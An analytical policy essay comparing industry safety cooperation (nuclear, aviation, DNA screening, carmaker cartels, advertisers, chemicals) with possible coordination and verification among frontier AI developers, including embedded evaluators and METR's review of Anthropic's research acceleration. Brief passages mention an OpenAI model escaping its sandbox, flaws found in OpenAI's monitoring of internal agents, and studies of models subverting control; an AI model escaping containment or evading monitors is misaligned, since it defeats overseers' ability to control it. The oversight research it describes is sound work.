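The biggest difference between AI developers and the nuclear utilities of 1979 is that most of the utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing each other their faults. AI developers are more like the start-ups now designing new kinds of reactor, which do compete with each other. INPO is trying to work with these start-ups, but they want to protect their designs. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them before they will talk.

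### Airlines that pool their flight data

Airlines compete for customers, which makes their cooperation on safety more encouraging for AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited them as a precedent in September 2026 when describing his company's talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Two plane crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within a decade. That autumn the FAA, airlines and manufacturers set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and gave it the same goal, according to a timeline from ASIAS, the data-sharing programme that grew out of CAST.

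CAST studied the causes of past accidents and picked measures that would prevent the most deaths at a reasonable cost. Airlines then committed to carrying them out. These commitments were one reason the measures spread widely, according to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation.

As crashes became rare, CAST had fewer to learn from, so in 2007 it helped start a programme to look for near misses. Airlines contribute data from flight recorders and reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data for all of them, so no airline has to hand its records to a competitor. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), reported that 45 airlines had joined and that the programme could draw on data from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

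The FAA generally promises not to punish airlines or pilots for honest mistakes they report this way, but its inspectors check how airlines respond to the risks identified through the programme.

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE credits CAST with the whole fall, while the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* lists CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities." The FAA's version is more believable. For example, CAST helped identify one of its first measures, a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, but the FAA made that system compulsory, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them.

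CAST's effect can still be estimated as a range. If better aircraft and rules that the FAA would have adopted anyway account for a 50% cut in the risk, CAST cut the remaining risk from 50% of its original level to 17%, a reduction of about two thirds. If those other causes account for a 70% cut, CAST reduced the remaining risk by about 43%, which would still be a major achievement for a mostly voluntary programme.

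Collecting data doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopters' route.

AI developers have near misses too, such as the escape of OpenAI's model from its sandbox. A neutral analyst could collect such cases from every developer without revealing whose model was involved. But airlines fly the same few types of aircraft through the same weather, so a remedy that works for one usually works for the others, whereas AI developers build different models and keep their methods secret. Airlines also have a clear measure of success in the number of people killed. AI developers have no agreed measure, so a similar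 programme could run for ten years without anyone knowing whether it had worked.

### DNA companies that screen orders

Some companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send them, then ship it to the customers' laboratories. This is useful for research, but someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them.

In 2009 five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members use a common protocol to screen both the ordered sequence and the customer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC)*. If a sequence matches part of a dangerous organism, the company checks whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it, and refuses the order if the buyer doesn't.

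Little enforces the protocol besides the members' reputations. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the protocol closely follows US health department guidance, which is also voluntary. The consortium represents most of the world's capacity to make genes. An older estimate from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, put its members' market share at about 80%, so roughly one order in five probably went unscreened.

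Screening 80% of orders can stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them. The protocol will therefore catch careless or ignorant buyers, who may pick a supplier at random, much more often than capable ones, who are the most dangerous.

Members' screening can also miss dangerous orders. In an experiment that became public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the order. No one knows how many attacks screening has prevented, and there may have been no attempts.

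The industry has done better at fixing a shared flaw. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised the DNA encoding them. They privately told the software's makers and worked with them on a fix before publishing the problem in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. Rival AI developers might respond the same way to a jailbreak that works on all their models.

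Of the three successes, the DNA companies are the closest parallel to frontier developers. A few large companies take precautions that cost them money, while others can sell the same product without them. The competitive pressure grows as DNA becomes cheaper, because staff still have to investigate suspicious orders, and that cost makes up a growing share of the price. In AI, developers of open-weight models are the equivalent of the companies that don't screen. That gap is harder to close because developers can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a DNA company can start screening at any time.

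### American carmakers and smog

In the 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. American carmakers responded by researching pollution controls together, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents royalty-free. The agreement looked public-spirited because a good device would quickly reach every car, but it also meant that no company could gain an advantage by inventing one.

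In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to install pollution controls only on dates they set together. One of these controls was a device that sends fumes that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. The government said that carmakers could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that some had been willing to, but that they had agreed to wait until 1963.

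In 1964 the carmakers told California that they couldn't have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by other companies, so new cars would need one from the 1966 model year. The carmakers soon found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

The carmakers settled later in 1969, before trial, without admitting guilt, and promised not to restrain competition over pollution controls. The allegations remain unproven, although the events of 1964 are hard to explain if the companies were already moving as fast as they could.

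California's regulator relied on the carmakers to say what was technically possible. A regulator can usually test such claims by comparing rivals, because one may do what another calls impossible, but this doesn't work when they all give the same answer. California found out what was possible only because four outside companies had built their own devices.

AI developers could put governments in a similar position. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly said that nobody could yet protect model weights against a foreign intelligence service, officials would find it hard to disagree. A standards body should therefore let members publish their own views on what is feasible, especially when they think the others underestimate what safeguards can do.

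### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Forty years after the American settlement, German carmakers began doing something similar. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more can make the exhaust cleaner, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about the system.

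The European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies used those meetings to agree on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much AdBlue it would use on average. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhausts better than the law required, although the technology made it possible. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part.

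The Commission reduced the fines because this was its first cartel decision based purely on limiting technical development. The companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission also accepted some of their cooperation, telling them they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss the fluid's quality and jointly develop software for dosing it.

Nobody knows how much extra pollution the agreement caused, because nobody can say how large the tanks would otherwise have been. The case is separate from Volkswagen's better-known cheating in emissions tests, and the Commission did not find that the companies had colluded over that.

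The difference between the acceptable and unacceptable parts is useful for AI. An agreement that every developer will run a minimum set of tests leaves each of them free to run more. An agreement on exactly how many weeks to test a model would remove any reason to do better, and engineers could drift into one in a technical meeting without thinking of themselves as a cartel. An agreement to slow down is different because it limits capabilities rather than safety. But a company that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards could use talks about a slowdown to learn that its rivals were planning to avoid them too.

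### Advertisers and harmful content

The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful content online. It brought together big advertisers, their ad-buying agencies, and platforms. They agreed on common definitions of harmful content, including a "floor" for material that no advertisement should appear beside. Members could decide how to use the definitions. According to the federation's own figures, the share of advertising that appeared with illegal or harmful content fell from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023.

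On August 6, 2024, Elon Musk's social media platform X sued the federation and several advertisers. X alleged that they had used GARM to organise a boycott and together withheld billions of dollars because they disliked how it moderated content. Two days later, GARM said it would stop its work because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

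In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit, finding that X had "not stated an antitrust injury", according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. By then GARM had been closed for 19 months. Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that the federation settled with X in July and promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar.

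The case against the advertisers continues in a federal appeals court. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes its brief, which supports neither side but argues that Boyle treated two separate legal questions as one. In August the Justice Department sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS and other companies have asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

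In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of using GARM and another trade group to impose common standards. It said that the agencies should have competed to offer advertisers the best protection, and that shared minimum standards had let them avoid doing so. It also complained that websites with disfavoured political views had lost advertising because of the standards. The agencies settled, and a court approved orders that forbid them to agree on such standards. According to the FTC, Havas later became the last of the six biggest agencies to accept such an order.

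Because the agencies settled, no court has ruled on whether the standards broke the law. But the legal threat was enough to make GARM close, though it had not lost a case, and to make the agencies give up common standards.

An AI standards body could face the same accusation. If large customers agreed to buy only models that met the Standards Authority's requirements, a developer that failed could call this a boycott and say that the founders had agreed on minimum standards to avoid competing over safety. Musk's SpaceXAI would be a plausible plaintiff. Google and OpenAI could afford lawyers, but the body itself might not be able to, so its founders should agree in advance to pay for its defence.

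GARM also had less public sympathy than INPO or CAST. Almost everyone agrees that reactors shouldn't melt down, but people disagree bitterly about what counts as misinformation. AI safety covers both kinds of question. A standard on whether models help build biological weapons would be fairly safe politically, but a standard on political bias in their answers could fail as GARM did.

### Chemical companies that joined a programme

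In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme in which companies promise to keep improving their safety and environmental record. It began in Canada in 1985, and the American trade association made it a condition of membership a few years later.

In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, worked. They used the US government's records of toxic emissions to compare thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size and line of business. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly. The programme had no outside inspections in those years, and the industry association didn't expel companies that ignored it, so a heavily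 polluting company could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing anything.

A commitment that nobody checks can therefore attract the companies that most need cover for a poor record. The programme may still have done some good, since later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found fewer accidents among participants, though it also found worse pollution. An explosion is expensive for the company, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. AI developers are likewise likely to keep the voluntary commitments that protect themselves and neglect the ones that protect bystanders.

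The Deepwater Horizon commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably. It noted that the American association can expel members, and cited research that found pressure from executives at leading companies mattered more than formal penalties. But King and Lenox's emissions measurements are better evidence of what the programme changed.

### A pause by scientists

The best-known voluntary pause in research was among scientists, not companies. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, all of them stopped. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main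 funder of medical research, made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

The Asilomar pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists risked little more than a late publication. Few companies had money at stake, since the first big biotechnology firm, Genentech, started in 1976, after the pause had ended. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop when they agree on a danger, but it is little evidence of whether companies with investors would.

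### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions best explain why some of these efforts worked: one company's failure hurt the others, a regulator could step in, outsiders checked each company's work, and the rivals did not coordinate on market decisions such as launch dates and product quality.

| | One failure hurts all | Regulator in reserve | Outside check | No market decisions | Result |
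|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safer plants, with credit shared |
| CAST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% lower risk, with credit shared |
| IGSC | Partly | Barely | Rarely | Yes | Most orders screened, with large gaps |
| American carmakers | No | Yes, but poorly informed | No | No, allegedly | Alleged delays of about a year |
| German carmakers | No | Yes, but poorly informed | No | No | Fines of €875 million |
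| GARM | Partly | No | No | Disputed | Closed after a lawsuit |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No faster improvement |

The table suggests that no single condition is enough, though seven cases can't prove a rule, and people remember these because they turned out so well or so badly. The chemical companies had a shared reputation and a regulator, but nobody checked their work. The carmakers also had regulators but still agreed, or allegedly agreed, to do less than they could.

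There is some independent evidence on the value of regulation. From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore oil and gas rigs died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission took this as a sign that regulation and safety culture, rather than the work itself, explained the difference. The commission also gave an example of self-regulation, a voluntary programme begun in 2004 in which the SEC let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

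The commission also warned against having a lobbying group run such a body. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while also lobbying for the industry. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives five reasons for INPO's success, including its focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else". The Standards Authority would therefore do well not to lobby.

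As of December 2026, the AI industry only partly meets these conditions. A disaster at one developer would probably bring restrictions on all of them, so they share a reputation to some extent. But they don't insure each other, and they also gain from each other's embarrassments, as when users left ChatGPT for Claude over OpenAI's military deal.

Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has asked frontier developers to hire auditors by the end of the year. These outside checks are new, and each company can still choose who performs them.

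AI mostly lacks a regulator that can stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation only tests models, and the bills that would create a regulator with that power have not passed. Officials can still act, as they did when they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but they gave the company almost no notice. Nobody can tell an AI developer in advance what would happen if it ignored a warning, the way INPO could tell a utility.

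Whether the companies avoid market decisions depends on the form of cooperation. They can share information about flaws and test each other's released models while each still chooses its own products, prices and launch dates. For these forms, one of the four conditions holds, two hold partly and the regulator is mostly missing. An agreement to slow down would do the most to give developers more time, but it is itself a decision about when products reach the market, so none of the four conditions fully holds for it. In aviation, CAST's members worked out which warning system would save the most lives, and the FAA then made every airline install it. AI developers could likewise avoid making the market decision themselves by working out together what a safe waiting period would be and leaving a regulator to impose it.

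## Trust, verification and developers who stay out

A waiting period achieves nothing if companies secretly use their new models, so each company has to believe that the others are waiting. Their recent history gives them little reason to believe this. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and their findings could make up for some of the missing trust. But other capable developers have let in far fewer outsiders, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

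### Reasons for distrust

Lawsuits are the most visible sign of distrust. In September 2025 Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied it, and a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. Even if true, the accusation would be weak evidence that OpenAI would break a safety agreement. But a company that suspects a rival of theft won't let that rival's staff inspect its training code, so the inspectors have to come from somewhere else. In a separate suit, which a judge sent to a jury in January 2026, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose as a charity. This accusation is more relevant because it is about breaking a promise, though it comes from a competitor and mainly concerns OpenAI's corporate structure.

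Companies also resent losing staff to each other. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several of them, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told colleagues it felt as if someone had broken into their home. Hiring a rival's staff doesn't break a safety agreement, and it makes secret cheating riskier because people who change jobs know what their old employer was doing. But it also gives companies a reason to fear slowing down. Researchers who want to train the best model in the world may leave during a pause, and a company outside the agreement could hire them.

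Safety promises that companies later weakened are a much better reason for distrust. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors sped ahead. OpenAI retreated faster from Altman's pledge, made on September 12, 2026, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot programme much more restrictive.

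Anthropic's excuse is the one a company in a stag hunt would give, and an agreement that bound its rivals would remove it. OpenAI's retreat is harder to explain that way, because a company can admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. Each company had made its promise alone and could change it without anyone else's consent. A shared agreement could require, for example, 90 days' notice before anyone withdraws. This would give the others time to react if a company changed its mind, though it wouldn't stop one that meant to cheat.

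Public investors are a newer worry. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and shareholders who bought them expecting growth may object to delays. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the shares rose, which was a reassuring first sign. But that delay seems to have cost little, and a company with falling sales would find a long delay much harder to defend.

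Selling shares can also make a company more candid, because misleading investors about something important is illegal. Rivals can read the company's filings too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

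### What a company would have to prove

The evidence that developers need from one another depends on what each has promised. If a company promised not to start a large training run, the others need to know how many chips it is using and for what, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. If it promised to wait before using a new model in its research, they need to know which models its staff and AI agents are using internally. If it promised to run certain tests, they need to know that the testers examined the model the company actually uses, with enough time and access to find problems.

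| Means of checking | What it can see | What it could expose to rivals | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, plans, logs and staff | Methods and unreleased models, if someone leaks | Keep forbidden work outside the evaluators' access |
| Visiting auditors | Test records, access logs, written procedures | Less, because they ask agreed questions | Behave well only around the visit |
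| Records of computing | How many chips run, when and how hard | The size and timing of training runs | Use undeclared chips, or disguise the work |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know, including intentions | Potentially anything | Tell very few people |

Records of computation are the hardest to fake on a large scale. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the company keeps a record of its data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, then repeat small parts of the declared training to see whether the snapshots match. If 1% of a company's chips were doing forbidden work, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The method works only for chips the inspectors know about.

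Whistleblowers can reveal information that no log contains, such as an order to hide something. Suppose 100 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only 10 people know, the chance falls to about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative because real colleagues influence each other, but automating research makes secrets easier to keep. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some staff of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. Secretly breaking an agreement with a competitor might not count as such a danger, so companies that make these agreements should also promise not to punish anyone who reports a breach.

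Embedded evaluators can combine several kinds of evidence, because they can read the logs and then ask staff about them. Amodei considers them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. That precedent is mixed, because supervisors with access can still fail to act. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners inside the largest American banks, knew in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, but its own 2017 review found that it had failed to follow up. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes the problem well.

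### How far evaluators have got inside

Outside testers used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs.

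Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, on company computers and in its offices, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Under METR's earlier, weaker terms, Anthropic could have blocked or redacted Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed part of the company's August report, but it did neither.

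Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice because it has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to sell services built on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

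On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the means of aligning or controlling them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits on access. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain those limits, so readers will at least know what Apollo couldn't check.

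In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord of September. Four months also falls short of the recommendation in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for continuous assessment with a detailed report at least every quarter.

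Even a short period of outside testing can find faults in a developer's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

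Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have publicly backed embedded evaluators, but Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft have announced nothing comparable to Anthropic's arrangement. Google and Meta did join Anthropic and OpenAI in a month-long pilot early in 2026, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used to assess the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. Meta's participation is encouraging because its chief executive has shown little enthusiasm for outside oversight.

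Using the same evaluator at several companies makes their results easier to compare, but it puts more secrets in one place. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the spring. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR found no sign that they had obtained anything sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping evaluators on the host company's computers, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk.

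### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available test of whether outsiders can judge how fast a company is progressing. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

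The August report raised a more awkward problem, because Anthropic was less definite in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its progress. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The company crosses it when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

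METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible but understated the speed-up, because few readers would have guessed that the figure could be so close to 2. METR could detect this only because it had access to the private version.

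METR then made its own estimate. Between August 12 and October 29, its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration.

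Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is believable, because the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them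 on the same grounds. METR observed that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### What outside checking can and can't do

Anyone who watched only public releases would probably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that such an observer could argue that nothing had changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The faster trend became clear only from the scores of unreleased models, which were already helping Anthropic's researchers.

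The acceleration wouldn't have shown up in records of computing either. METR was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If rivals had agreed to limit only how fast each company's training compute could grow, Anthropic could have stayed within that limit while its progress doubled. An agreement would therefore also have to cover the use of AI in research, which is much harder to see from outside.

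Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, used its result to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Overall progress comes from growth in computing and better algorithms, so if computing grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of improvement rises with the square root of each, labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, which METR considered very loose evidence, staff estimated a twelvefold speed-up in their own work. If the true figure is anywhere near ten, a developer that cheats by secretly using a new model for a month gains far more than it would have a year ago.

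METR's estimate is too imprecise to enforce a cap on the rate of progress. If companies had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their old pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would not have shown whether Anthropic had complied. Evaluators can more easily check specific facts, such as whether pretraining has started or which model the researchers are using, so Amodei's waiting period would be easier to verify than a cap.

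Anthropic also controlled what METR could check. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the evaluation it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Rivals would want this information during a slowdown, when each company claims to be spending the extra time on safety. An agreement should list what evaluators may see, so that the host company can't withdraw access later.

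METR disclosed that it took no money from Anthropic, but that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Evaluators disagree about what their job should be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test developers' specific safety claims. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to test. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly because sharing it privately between companies has proved very difficult, so rivals mostly learn from each other's public reports.

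Apollo's approach suits the start of a pause, because an evaluator can test the claim "we have stopped pretraining". Cotra's concern applies to the end of a pause, when somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to continue. Publishing all the evidence for that judgment would reveal the methods that Anthropic redacted, but rivals might accept METR's verdict without seeing the evidence if METR were also checking them with the same method and access.

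### Developers outside an agreement

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, so it is only partly an outsider. SpaceXAI has stayed out of the Forum, though Musk has backed embedded evaluators and testing by rivals. Neither company has promised to slow down. Both can afford to train frontier models, so if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made an agreement, each would still worry about Meta and SpaceXAI.

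Smaller firms are less of a threat at first, because few of them can afford to train at the frontier. But a pause would help them catch up, since they could attract investors and restless researchers from the companies that had stopped. An agreement could exempt them until their models reached a set level of capability, when its members would ask them to join.

Developers of open-weight models are a bigger problem because even if they join an agreement, anyone who has already downloaded their models can keep training them. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, and American law is hard to enforce against them.

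The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

These gaps limit how long the leaders can slow down before others overtake them. Let G be the lead in months, T the length of the slowdown in months, and q the leaders' speed during it as a fraction of normal. If everyone else continues at the leaders' normal speed, the lead at the end is G − (1 − q)T. The table uses leads of 3 months overall and 6.5 months in cybersecurity. A minus sign means the outsiders are ahead.

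| Length of slowdown | Full stop, overall | Full stop, cybersecurity | Half speed, overall | Half speed, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months | 5 months | 2.25 months | 5.75 months |
| 3 months | 0 | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | −3 months | 0.5 months | 0 | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | −9 months | −5.5 months | −3 months | 0.5 months |

The leaders could stop completely for three months, or work at half speed for six, before an open-weight model caught up overall. The usual objection to a pause, that less careful developers would get ahead, is therefore weak against a six-week delay but strong against a year-long halt.

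The leaders may have more time than this. Outsiders partly follow the leaders, by copying published methods and distilling their models. If outsiders slowed to 60% of the leaders' normal speed once there was nothing new to copy, they would need five months to close a three-month lead, even if the leaders stopped completely. Measuring the lead in months may also understate it. If the leaders improve twice as fast as their followers, a three-month lead is worth six months of the followers' progress. The measurements also cover only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, though outsiders may have unreleased models too.

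After an outsider catches up, the leaders' safety work still makes their own models safer. Their restrictions on dangerous capabilities lose most of their value once the outsider catches up, but that happens later in cybersecurity than in overall capability.

### Chips, export controls and China

A slowdown longer than several months would require outsiders to slow down too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed even the standards body that the White House considered in the summer. Both have commercial reasons. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models, and Meta has been trying to catch up with the leaders. Zuckerberg has also argued since 2025 that individuals should have their own superintelligence, rather than a few institutions controlling it. Huang warned in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, blaming Western regulation and energy costs,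 but later softened this to say that China was close behind.

Huang's argument is strongest against a long slowdown by American companies alone, because that would let Chinese developers overtake them. Amodei answers that the US should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict sales of advanced chips. If controls kept Chinese developers at three quarters of the leaders' normal speed, a three-month lead would survive a full stop of four months. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had encouraged China to build its own chips. He could well be right in the long run, but the outcome of a pause of a few months depends on the chips that Chinese developers have now. Both men have a financial interest, because Chinese models take customers from Anthropic and Chinese customers buy chips from Nvidia.

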